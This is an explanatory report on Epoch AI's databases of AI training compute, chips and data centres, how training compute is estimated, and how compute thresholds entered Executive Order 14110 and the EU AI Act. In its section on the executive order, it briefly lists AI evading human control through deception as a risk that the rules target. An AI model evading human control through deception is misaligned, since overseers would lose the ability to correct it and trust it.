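# Epoch AI's compute and model datasets as shared evidence for AI governance

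## What Epoch AI measures and who uses it

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects and estimates figures on the amount of computation used to train AI models, the types of chip involved, the number of those chips sold, and the size of the data centres that house them. It publishes these figures in open databases used by government bodies, international agencies, think tanks, journalists and AI companies. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the group's start to 2021, when volunteers began gathering information on hundreds of machine-learning models.

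Epoch AI is a small organisation. Its impact report for 2025 lists 21 full-time staff and $5 million of spending, which was 70% more than the year before (Epoch AI, 2026). Until early 2025 it worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles administration for a project that isn't a legal entity. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* names Rethink Priorities, another research nonprofit, as its sponsor. Since early 2025 it has been an independent 501(c)(3), the tax status of American charities, with a board of four that includes its director, Jaime Sevilla. It may soon grow, since Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from its main funder, Coefficient Giving, more than four times its 2025 spending.

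### Training compute and compute thresholds

Much of the legal interest in Epoch AI's work concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, which chip makers use to give a chip's speed in operations per second. In its model database, Epoch AI counts the compute used in both pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and the fine-tuning that adjusts the model afterwards.

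In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numerical values). Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the chips and their running time, and at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the size of the model and its training data. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024, would need nearly thirteen years to do 8 × 10^23 operations, even running without pause at its rated peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Developers finish such a job in weeks or months by running thousands of chips at once.

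A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about twelve times the compute used to train Llama 2-70B.

Regulators like training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before they train a model. Legislators who want developers to test a powerful model, report it or guard it against theft need those duties to begin before its public release, and most other ways of identifying powerful models come too late for that. Capabilities can't be measured until there is a model to test, and user counts and revenue arrive later still. But developers have to decide in advance how large the model will be, how much data to train it on and how many chips to reserve, and they can calculate the expected compute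 from these plans. They then know before training starts whether the rule will apply, and so does the regulator if the law requires notification. Compute is still only a proxy for what legislators care about. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*. At that pace, the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. Anyone who drafts or revises a threshold therefore needs to know how many models exceed it now and how many will in two years, which requires a list of models with a compute figure for each.

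### The databases

Epoch AI maintains datasets on AI models and AI hardware. The oldest and largest, *AI models*, goes back to 1950. *Machine learning hardware* catalogues the chips, and *AI chip sales* estimates how many of them their designers have sold. *GPU clusters* covers groups of installed chips that work together as one large computer, and *Data centers* covers the sites that house them.

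| Database | What one row records | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | One trained model, with its developer, date, size, training data, hardware and training compute | 3,731 (November 2026) |
| Machine learning hardware | One variant of one chip, with its computing speed, physical details and release price | Over 180 (November 2026) |
| GPU clusters | One cluster at one point in time, usually the date it began to operate | Over 500 (marked as deprecated in 2026) |
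| AI data centres (earlier "Frontier Data Centers") | One site, with its power, computing capacity, cost and building timeline | 99 (November 2026) |
| AI chip sales | Estimated sales of one chip type in one calendar quarter | No total given; covers six chip designers |

If an owner substantially upgrades a GPU cluster, Epoch AI adds a new entry and links it to the old one, so the table has more rows than there are physical clusters. A data centre may be a single building or a campus; Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. Each row in the sales database gives an estimate and a range. For example, a row from Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates 147,645 units of Nvidia's A100 chip for the first quarter of 2022, with a range of about 113,000 to 191,000. The same row converts the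 units into 46,554 H100-equivalents, which express the computing power of any AI chip as a multiple of one H100.

All of the databases are incomplete. Of the 3,731 models, 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute, and 1,128 count as notable, meaning they meet at least one of Epoch AI's criteria, such as a record result, many citations or historical importance. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database had captured 45% of the world's AI computing capacity by November 2026, with a range of 30% to 78%. The GPU cluster database covered only 10–20% of global capacity as of March 2025.

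Epoch AI's model counts and definitions change, and its pages don't always agree. In July 2026 the model database page gave the total as over 3,500 models, but a summary online in September still gave it as 3,200. One page sets the threshold for a highly cited model at 1,000 citations, while the current inclusion rules set it at 5,000. The database page defines a "frontier model" as one of the ten largest by training compute at release, while the documentation limits the term to the five largest. Counts in two official documents that each cite "Epoch AI's notable models" may therefore cover different things if the data were downloaded a year apart.

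Epoch AI has added other databases to these five, with estimates of which companies own the world's AI chips, how much computing power the leading developers use, and how much of the scarce components each chip designer consumes. The newest database, on chip imports, dates from November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) use it in *The Epoch Brief* to report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

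### Why outsiders have to estimate

National statistical offices survey how firms use AI, but none appears to publish how much computation went into training individual models, even though there are official statistics on steel output and electricity use. The public therefore relies on what companies choose to disclose, which is less than is needed to estimate training compute. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), a statement of Epoch AI's purpose, Sevilla argued that most information about AI stays by default with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get "a limited and delayed view".

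Most entries in Epoch AI's model database lack the figures needed to work out training compute from hardware. An analyst needs to know how many chips the developer used, for how long, and what share of their peak speed the run achieved. Epoch AI has the number of chips for 23% of its models, the training time for 15%, and utilisation, the usual measure of that share, for 63 out of 3,731. Some figures are trade secrets, but the database also includes decades of academic work by researchers who may never have thought them worth recording. Developers' statements can also be too vague to use, such as Epoch AI's examples of "months" of training time and "trillions" of data points.

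Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many units they sell, so Epoch AI infers the number from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nvidia has disclosed the most. For data centres, Epoch AI relies mainly on satellite images, local building and air-quality permits, and company statements. Even a complete account of a data centre may not show who uses it, because cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon rent capacity to AI developers and, as Epoch AI notes, the terms for any given site are often secret.

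Most of what Epoch AI publishes is inferred from partial evidence. Epoch acknowledges this in the data by labeling each model according to how far off its recorded values might be. Even the best label, "Confident", means only that the values are accurate to within a factor of three. Estimates this rough can show whether a model far from a legal threshold is above or below it, but they can leave the status of a model near the threshold in doubt.

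### Four kinds of use

Epoch AI gives its data away under a licence that requires only credit, so much of the use can be traced. A credit shows that somebody used a figure, but not how much the figure mattered. Separating four cases helps to judge that.

Authors most often cite Epoch AI's figures as background. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), a newsletter article on the investment boom, addresses a caveat about where technology companies spend their money by citing Epoch AI's estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The article's main argument doesn't depend on the estimate. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The mentions it highlights include a Federal Reserve research note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI. This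 count is good evidence of reach, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as one that a whole argument depends on.

When analysts use Epoch AI's data in their own calculations, any errors in the data carry through to the results. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, told Epoch AI that a report on Germany's AI compute strategy had relied heavily on the GPU cluster database to compare the country with the rest of the world. That comparison is limited by the database's thin coverage. Epoch AI believes that the distribution in its sample is broadly representative, but warns that reporting is uneven across companies and sectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* draws on Epoch AI's data-centre database. The study's author had helped to build that database, so the study is an example of the data being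 used but not an independent check on it.

Governments and companies also commission advice from Epoch AI. It reported 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and its clients include the European Commission's AI Office and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. These contracts are strong evidence that officials wanted advice, but the advice itself may not be public. Epoch AI prefers to publish its work but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

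Epoch AI says that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations. As an example of what it will do, it describes estimating how many developers a compute threshold would affect and pointing out that the threshold must rise if its scope is to stay limited. That statement is conditional, but for an official who has already decided to keep the scope limited, it is nearly the same as a recommendation to raise the threshold.

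The last case, in which a figure changed a decision, is the hardest to prove. One would need to know what officials intended before they saw the figure and what they decided afterwards, and to have a text of their own that connects the two, such as a recital in a law, an explanatory memorandum or a minute. Officials' earlier intentions rarely become public. Officials also read many sources at once, and negotiators may settle on a number for political reasons and later cite a figure that supports it but did not influence their choice.

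Epoch AI's own evidence does not meet this standard. The testimonials in its impact report come from a survey of people it describes as benefiting from its work, and one of them, Luke Muehlhauser, is a managing director at Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder. He says that Epoch AI's reports have often supplied values for an analysis that informs the funder's grantmaking. Fox says that the German report "informed conversations with senior policymakers". Neither identifies a decision that would have been different without Epoch AI's work. Sevilla comes closest in Epoch AI's 2025 statement, where he writes that the organisation has repeatedly worked with the UK department to inform the department's policy decisions. He does not name the decisions, and he adds that Epoch AI cannot divulge details of upcoming regulation.

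## 2018 to 2022: the first databases and how training compute is estimated

Epoch AI took its two main methods of estimating training compute from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018). Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez picked 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had disclosed enough to allow an estimate. They reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and had grown more than 300,000-fold in all. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistor counts on chips double every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. Some older pages, such as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, quote a doubling time of 3.5 months from an earlier version of the post.

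Amodei and Hernandez wrote partly for policymakers, who they thought needed to prepare for the trend early rather than react to it. When OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959, it recommended that policymakers consider increasing funding for academic AI research, because some of it was becoming too expensive for universities.

Fifteen systems are very few for estimating a trend, so a handful of new ones could change the result. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, was trained with only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Lyzhov put the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years. If a legislator had set a threshold at ten times the largest training run at the time, developers would have reached it in under a year at OpenAI's rate,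 and in more than six and a half years at Lyzhov's.

### The 2022 dataset

In 2021, volunteers began collecting data for a much longer list. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) presented 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, three times as many as any earlier dataset. Its six authors belonged to six institutions, five of them universities. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded Sevilla.

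To qualify as a milestone, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or historical significance. Recent papers have had little time to be cited, so for models from 2020 onwards the authors relied on their own judgement.

They split the history into three trends:

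| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months | About 1.5× |
| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months | About 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months | About 2.3× |

People quote slightly different numbers from the paper because it rounds them differently in different sections. For example, the doubling time before 2010 is 20 months in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion.

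The evidence for the first change in growth rate, around 2010, is fairly strong. Training compute had grown roughly in line with Moore's law for half a century, then began doubling about every six months as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became widespread. Moving the start of the faster period from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the result.

The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is weaker. The trend begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go-playing system, and consists of large companies' models trained with ten to a hundred times more compute than the rest of the field. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. A looser cut-off increased the group from 20 models to 32 and lengthened the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction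 and that the slower growth among the largest models might be noise. They also listed possible causes for a real slowdown, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and limits on budgets. Another possibility was that companies had trained larger models and not published them.

The paper also explains most of the disagreement with OpenAI. Limiting the paper's data to OpenAI's period, from 2012 to the end of 2017, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. OpenAI had fitted a single trend to ordinary models and the first very large ones, so the sudden arrival of the large ones looked like faster growth across all models. The two groups of researchers agreed reasonably well on how much compute individual models had used, but differed over which models and years to include in one trend. That choice still affects every growth rate estimated from the data.

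### Epoch's founding and the 2024 update

In 2022 the collectors turned their project into an organisation, at first called Epoch. Six of its seven founders had written the three-eras paper: Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Marius Hobbhahn, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos. The seventh was Eduardo Infante-Roldán.

In its founding announcement, Epoch said its mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. It called these core questions for the strategic decisions of "grantmakers, policy-makers, and technical researchers". The founders planned to gather data on past trends and use it in quantitative forecasts. They listed compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it needs, only among the topics they might take up as opportunities arose. They had built the database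 for forecasting, and its use for legal thresholds came later.

According to the announcement, Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had already featured the 2022 paper. In the comments, a reader worried that publicity about the benefits of scale could encourage companies to train ever larger models. A member of Epoch replied that the group had dropped projects or cut information from articles at least three times over such concerns, but thought that people working on AI safety should generally be more open.

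By 2024 the staff had tripled the number of compute estimates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6, close to the rate of about fourfold in the 2022 data. This is good evidence that the original result for notable models did not depend on which hundred or so systems the volunteers found, although the same organisation did both analyses with similar methods.

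Estimates for shorter periods are much less certain. The 2024 analysis found that compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since February 2022, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. At the bottom of that range, compute takes more than five and a half years to grow tenfold, and at the top it takes about eleven months. A legislator could not have told from two years of data whether growth was speeding up or slowing down, even though the central figure looks steady.

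Epoch AI now reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four- to sixfold. This estimate covers only models that ranked among the five largest at release. It doesn't contradict the figure of 4.1 times a year for all notable models since 2010, because it describes a narrower group over a shorter period. It does fit badly with the large-scale trend in the 2022 paper, in which compute grew by only about 2.3 times a year. The groups aren't identical, but anyone who had used the 2022 figure to predict the size of the largest training runs would have predicted far too little growth.

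### Counting the operations

When it has enough information, Epoch AI works out training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its documentation that explains the calculations, gives a shortcut for language models built on the transformer, the standard design:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. If the developer trains the model on the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

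The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations each parameter requires for each token. A parameter is a weight on a connection between two artificial neurons. Two of the six operations occur in the forward pass, when the model processes the text and produces a prediction. In this pass, the computer multiplies the incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum.

The other four belong to the backward pass, in which the training software compares the prediction with the correct answer and works back through the layers to calculate how to improve the weights. At each layer, it calculates how the error would change if the weights changed, which determines how to adjust them. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it needs for the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass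 takes 2 + 2 = 4. Adjusting the weights adds very little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the full derivation, with separate formulas for other types of neural network.

Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. Some authors count the pair as a single operation, but Epoch AI counts two, so it has to double those authors' figures before entering them.

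The shortcut also assumes that every parameter takes part in the arithmetic once per token, which isn't quite true. Epoch AI's worked example is the original transformer of 2017, which had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words into lists of numbers. The computer only looks these numbers up, so they require almost no arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. Such tables make up a tiny share of the parameters in today's much larger language models, so the problem mostly disappears.

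A bigger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models. Parts of such a model consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Epoch AI therefore counts only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token.

If a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and each token uses 40 billion parameters, the correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25, which would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 when it is well below. The accuracy of an estimate for this kind of model depends on information about how many parameters each token uses, which a headline parameter count doesn't include.

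### Counting the chip time

The hardware-based estimate ignores the model's design and starts from the machines:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Developers often report the number of chips and the training time together as chip-hours or chip-days. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the chip's peak speed. Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

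Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI disclosed that training took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. The V100's peak is 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying the number of days, the 86,400 seconds in a day, the peak rate and the utilisation gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI used its judgement for two of those inputs, the utilisation and the number format. OpenAI hadn't reported the utilisation, which Epoch AI says is usually 30–50% in large training runs. Choosing 50% instead of 30% would raise the result by two-thirds. The number format matters because chips work faster when they store each number with fewer digits, so one chip has several peak speeds. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format because a large company had trained the model in 2020 and would have had good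 reason to save money. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers didn't report the format, uncertainty about how they had used the chip could change the result by a factor of four.

When a paper doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI's guide suggests using the average speed of the chips that other researchers used in the same year, which Epoch AI calculated from 35 publications. The resulting estimate reflects typical practice that year more than the particular model.

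Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method often requires an assumed utilisation rate. The hardware method is still a useful check. Amodei and Hernandez used it that way in 2018, for example on AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and two graphics cards running for five to six days at 33% utilisation gave 5.0 × 10^17. When Epoch AI later applied both methods to a few other models, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. This agreement shows that the formulas are sound, but it can't reveal a false or misleading disclosure, because both calculations rely on what the developer has published. The models that allow both calculations are also the best-documented ones.

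*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) presents the same two methods as ways for developers to measure their own compute. Heim and Sevilla co-wrote the study, which was done for the European Commission.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and disclosed enough about it to allow both calculations. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives:

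6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilisation of about 40%. The H100's rated peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second applies to 8-bit numbers. Meta used a 16-bit format, for which the peak is half as high, about 9.9 × 10^14. At 3,600 seconds an hour, the chip time gives:

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

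Anyone who took the 8-bit speed from the data sheet by mistake would get 8.8 × 10^25.

The hardware-based result is 16% higher, most likely because the inputs cover different things. The 15.6 trillion tokens are the pre-training data, while the chip-hours may also include later fine-tuning and time lost to failures and restarts. The 40% utilisation figure describes how efficiently the chips worked while training was running normally, so applying it to every chip-hour makes the total too high. The two results would match if utilisation had averaged 34.5% over all the hours.

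The shortcut may also give a slightly low estimate, because it leaves out the operations by which a transformer compares each token with the others in the same passage. Their number depends on the length of the passage, and they don't correspond to any parameters. Meta's totals don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

For Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI's two estimates differ in the other direction, with the hardware estimate about 8% lower. Gaps of this size are normal even when a developer discloses an unusual amount. They don't affect Llama 3.1's legal position, since both of its estimates are around four times the EU threshold. If Meta had not disclosed the utilisation, Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% would have given an estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold.

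### When neither method works

If a developer discloses neither the model's size nor the training hardware, Epoch AI can try to infer training compute from benchmark scores. An analyst collects scores for models with known compute and fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark. The analyst then uses these curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's scores. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate more stable, and the analyst can add other evidence, such as how many chips the company owned.

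Developers keep getting better results from the same compute, so this approach would overestimate the compute used by a very efficient model. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also labels these estimates by method and warns researchers to exclude them from any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

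### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI's staff look for new models in news coverage, announcements from the main AI companies and benchmark results. To find older models, they have searched literature reviews, much-cited conference papers and other people's datasets. They try to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so a count of recent models tends to rise later.

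A model qualifies for the database if reliable documentation of it exists, if it learns from data and if somebody has actually trained it. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the staff then mark it as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
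- more than one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- comparable importance for some other reason, at the staff's discretion.

A benchmark counts as recognised if, for example, it has at least 100 citations or a peer-reviewed publication behind it. The staff can also accept other evidence. For GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, they accepted a comparison with rival models on a weather database that isn't itself a benchmark. If a developer releases several versions of a model, the staff prefer the one with the most compute.

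*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast based on Epoch AI's data, still gives the citation requirement as 1,000. The cost requirement rises automatically because it depends on the most expensive model so far. If that model cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone. The notable models are thus deliberately selected for importance and expense. They are suitable for studying frontier models, which legal thresholds are meant to cover, but can't show how much compute a typical AI model uses.

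Coverage also varies by period and field. In June 2026 the full database held 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards, but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. Epoch AI thinks its coverage is probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation than for language and vision.

Each entry links to a source, preferably the developer's own paper or announcement, and the staff add notes on how they arrived at the estimate. Readers can use these notes to repeat the calculation and change an assumption, such as the utilisation. Some smaller decisions follow fixed rules. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, the staff date a model 1 July when they know only its release year. Epoch AI uses a language model to fill in the number format, and it made errors in 4% of cases when the staff tested it on 192 entries.

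Since June 2024 the staff have defined the confidence labels as 90% confidence intervals:

| Label | Stated range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilisation had to be assumed |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Further details are ambiguous, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Key inputs are themselves estimates, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, where Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports |

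When Epoch AI labels an estimate of 10^25 FLOP "Confident", it thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is between about 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the label is "Speculative", the range is about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

These bands are wider than the errors the researchers expected in their earlier work. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be within a factor of two to three, and Sevilla and colleagues thought most of their estimates were accurate to within a factor of about two. The label may also exaggerate the uncertainty about compute, because it reflects whichever is least certain of training compute, parameter count and dataset size. An entry with a precise compute figure can therefore get a poor label because its dataset size is vague. But staff choose the label based on which inputs they had to assume, which doesn't test whether nine out of ten "Confident" values are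 within a factor of three.

Readers can report mistakes by email. The 2022 authors had hoped that open notes would lead to corrections, but they received few after publishing the dataset, which could mean that the data contained few errors or that few people had checked it. Later corrections are hard to trace from outside Epoch AI because its *Changelog* records changes to the documentation and definitions, not to the figures for individual models. Epoch AI updates the downloadable file every day, so an official who relies on a figure needs to keep a copy of the data or at least note the download date.

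## 2023 and 2024: compute thresholds enter US and EU rules

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. That December, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed on another threshold as part of the AI Act. Neither provision cites Epoch AI's database, though it would have been an obvious source for both numbers.

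### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. Developers would have to report their training plans, how they protected the model against theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

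A developer can't tell from that definition whether a model it hasn't trained yet will qualify. Section 4.2(b) therefore gave provisional figures, which applied until Commerce defined technical conditions of its own:

- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations, for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of proteins;
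- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for a computing cluster in a single data centre with internal network links of over 100 gigabits a second.

The last figure is a speed, and it applied to any owner of such a cluster, regardless of its use. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second would perform 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days at full utilisation, or in 29 days at the 40% utilisation that Meta reported for Llama 3.1. The figure thus covered sites where a company could train a reportable model in about a month. The order didn't specify a number format, so the number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 ranges from about 50,000 at their 8-bit peak to about 100,000 at their 16-bit peak.

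Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The provisional threshold was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size given above.

President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. By then, state legislators had begun writing compute thresholds into their own bills.

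### Article 51 of the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Assessors can establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 51(2), a model "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

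Because this is only a presumption, a model's compute doesn't settle its status. The provider of a model above the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk too, but someone first has to establish the model's capabilities by means other than compute.

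Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, "cumulative" compute includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). Epoch AI's figures cover pre-training and fine-tuning, so if a developer generated a lot of synthetic data, its model could have used more compute, as the Act counts it, than the database shows.

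Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so through delegated acts, which are rules the law empowers it to make itself. The paragraph gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they produce the same capabilities from less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it brings smaller developers above the threshold. Proposals to use this power began in 2025.

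| | Executive Order 14110 | AI Act, Article 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Signed 30 October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Agreed December 2023, adopted 13 June 2024, in effect from 2 August 2025 |
| General threshold | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | 10^25 floating-point operations |
| Biological-sequence models | 10^23 operations | No separate figure |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second | No figure |
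| Effect of exceeding it | Duty to report to the government | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with duties to notify, test and reduce risks |
| Who could change it | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |

### How the two numbers were chosen

Section 4.2 of the order and Article 51 of the Act give no reasons or sources for their numbers. In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of the policies using compute thresholds had justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a smaller or larger number. Both numbers are powers of ten, so they look more like rough judgements about what scale of model to cover than calculations from data.

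The purpose of the American figure is easier to guess. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024. They inferred from the threshold's coverage that the order was aimed at models beyond the current frontier, whose capabilities nobody could yet test. They did not claim to know what officials had discussed.

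The most authoritative statement about the European figure is no firmer. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues wrote that 10^25 was "likely" set to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Heim and Sevilla, two of Epoch AI's founders, co-wrote the study and worked with officials who had supported the legislation since 2020. If they had known that Epoch AI's data determined the number, they could naturally have mentioned it there, although the study was meant to advise on applying the Act, not to record its history. The editors also note that the centre began its internal study of the technical points in this chapter of the Act after the December 2023 agreement.

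Hooker thinks the American order's initial values probably shaped the discussion in the EU, and cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thought they had great "signaling power". The timing is consistent with this, since the EU negotiators reached agreement within weeks of the order. But they chose a number ten times lower, so American influence might explain why the Act has a compute threshold, but not why the threshold is 10^25.

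*Epoch AI Compute Trends*, an entry in Empirical Economics of AI's online catalogue of datasets, describes the database as "referenced in EU AI Act for compute thresholds". Neither Article 51 nor the passage of Recital 111 about which computation to count contains such a reference, and the entry doesn't point to any other passage. The site warns that its content may contain errors and that its compilers, who wrote some annotations with AI, are still checking them. The claim may confuse the Act with the literature about it, much of which cites Epoch AI.

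Epoch AI's data could have influenced either threshold, although no official text documents this. Legislators rarely name the datasets they consult, and a negotiator could have seen Epoch AI's figures in a chart or a newspaper.

### The GPT-4 estimate

The best argument that Epoch AI's data influenced the thresholds is that OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its training compute, so legislators who wanted a threshold that would cover GPT-4 had to rely on an outside estimate. Epoch AI's estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

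The GPT-4 estimate rests on second-hand reports, so Epoch labels it only "Speculative", with a range of 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the bottom of that range, GPT-4 would have used less compute than Llama 2-70B, and at the top it would have used about six times the American threshold. Even the range for a "Confident" label, 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would include values on both sides of the European threshold.

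It isn't clear whether negotiators could have used the estimate. Heim and Koessler cite Epoch AI for GPT-4 being above 10^25, but they describe the situation in July 2024, seven months after the agreement. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't show when staff entered the figure. Anyone who saw it in 2023 could not have worked out the range given above, because the labels only became numerical ranges in June 2024.

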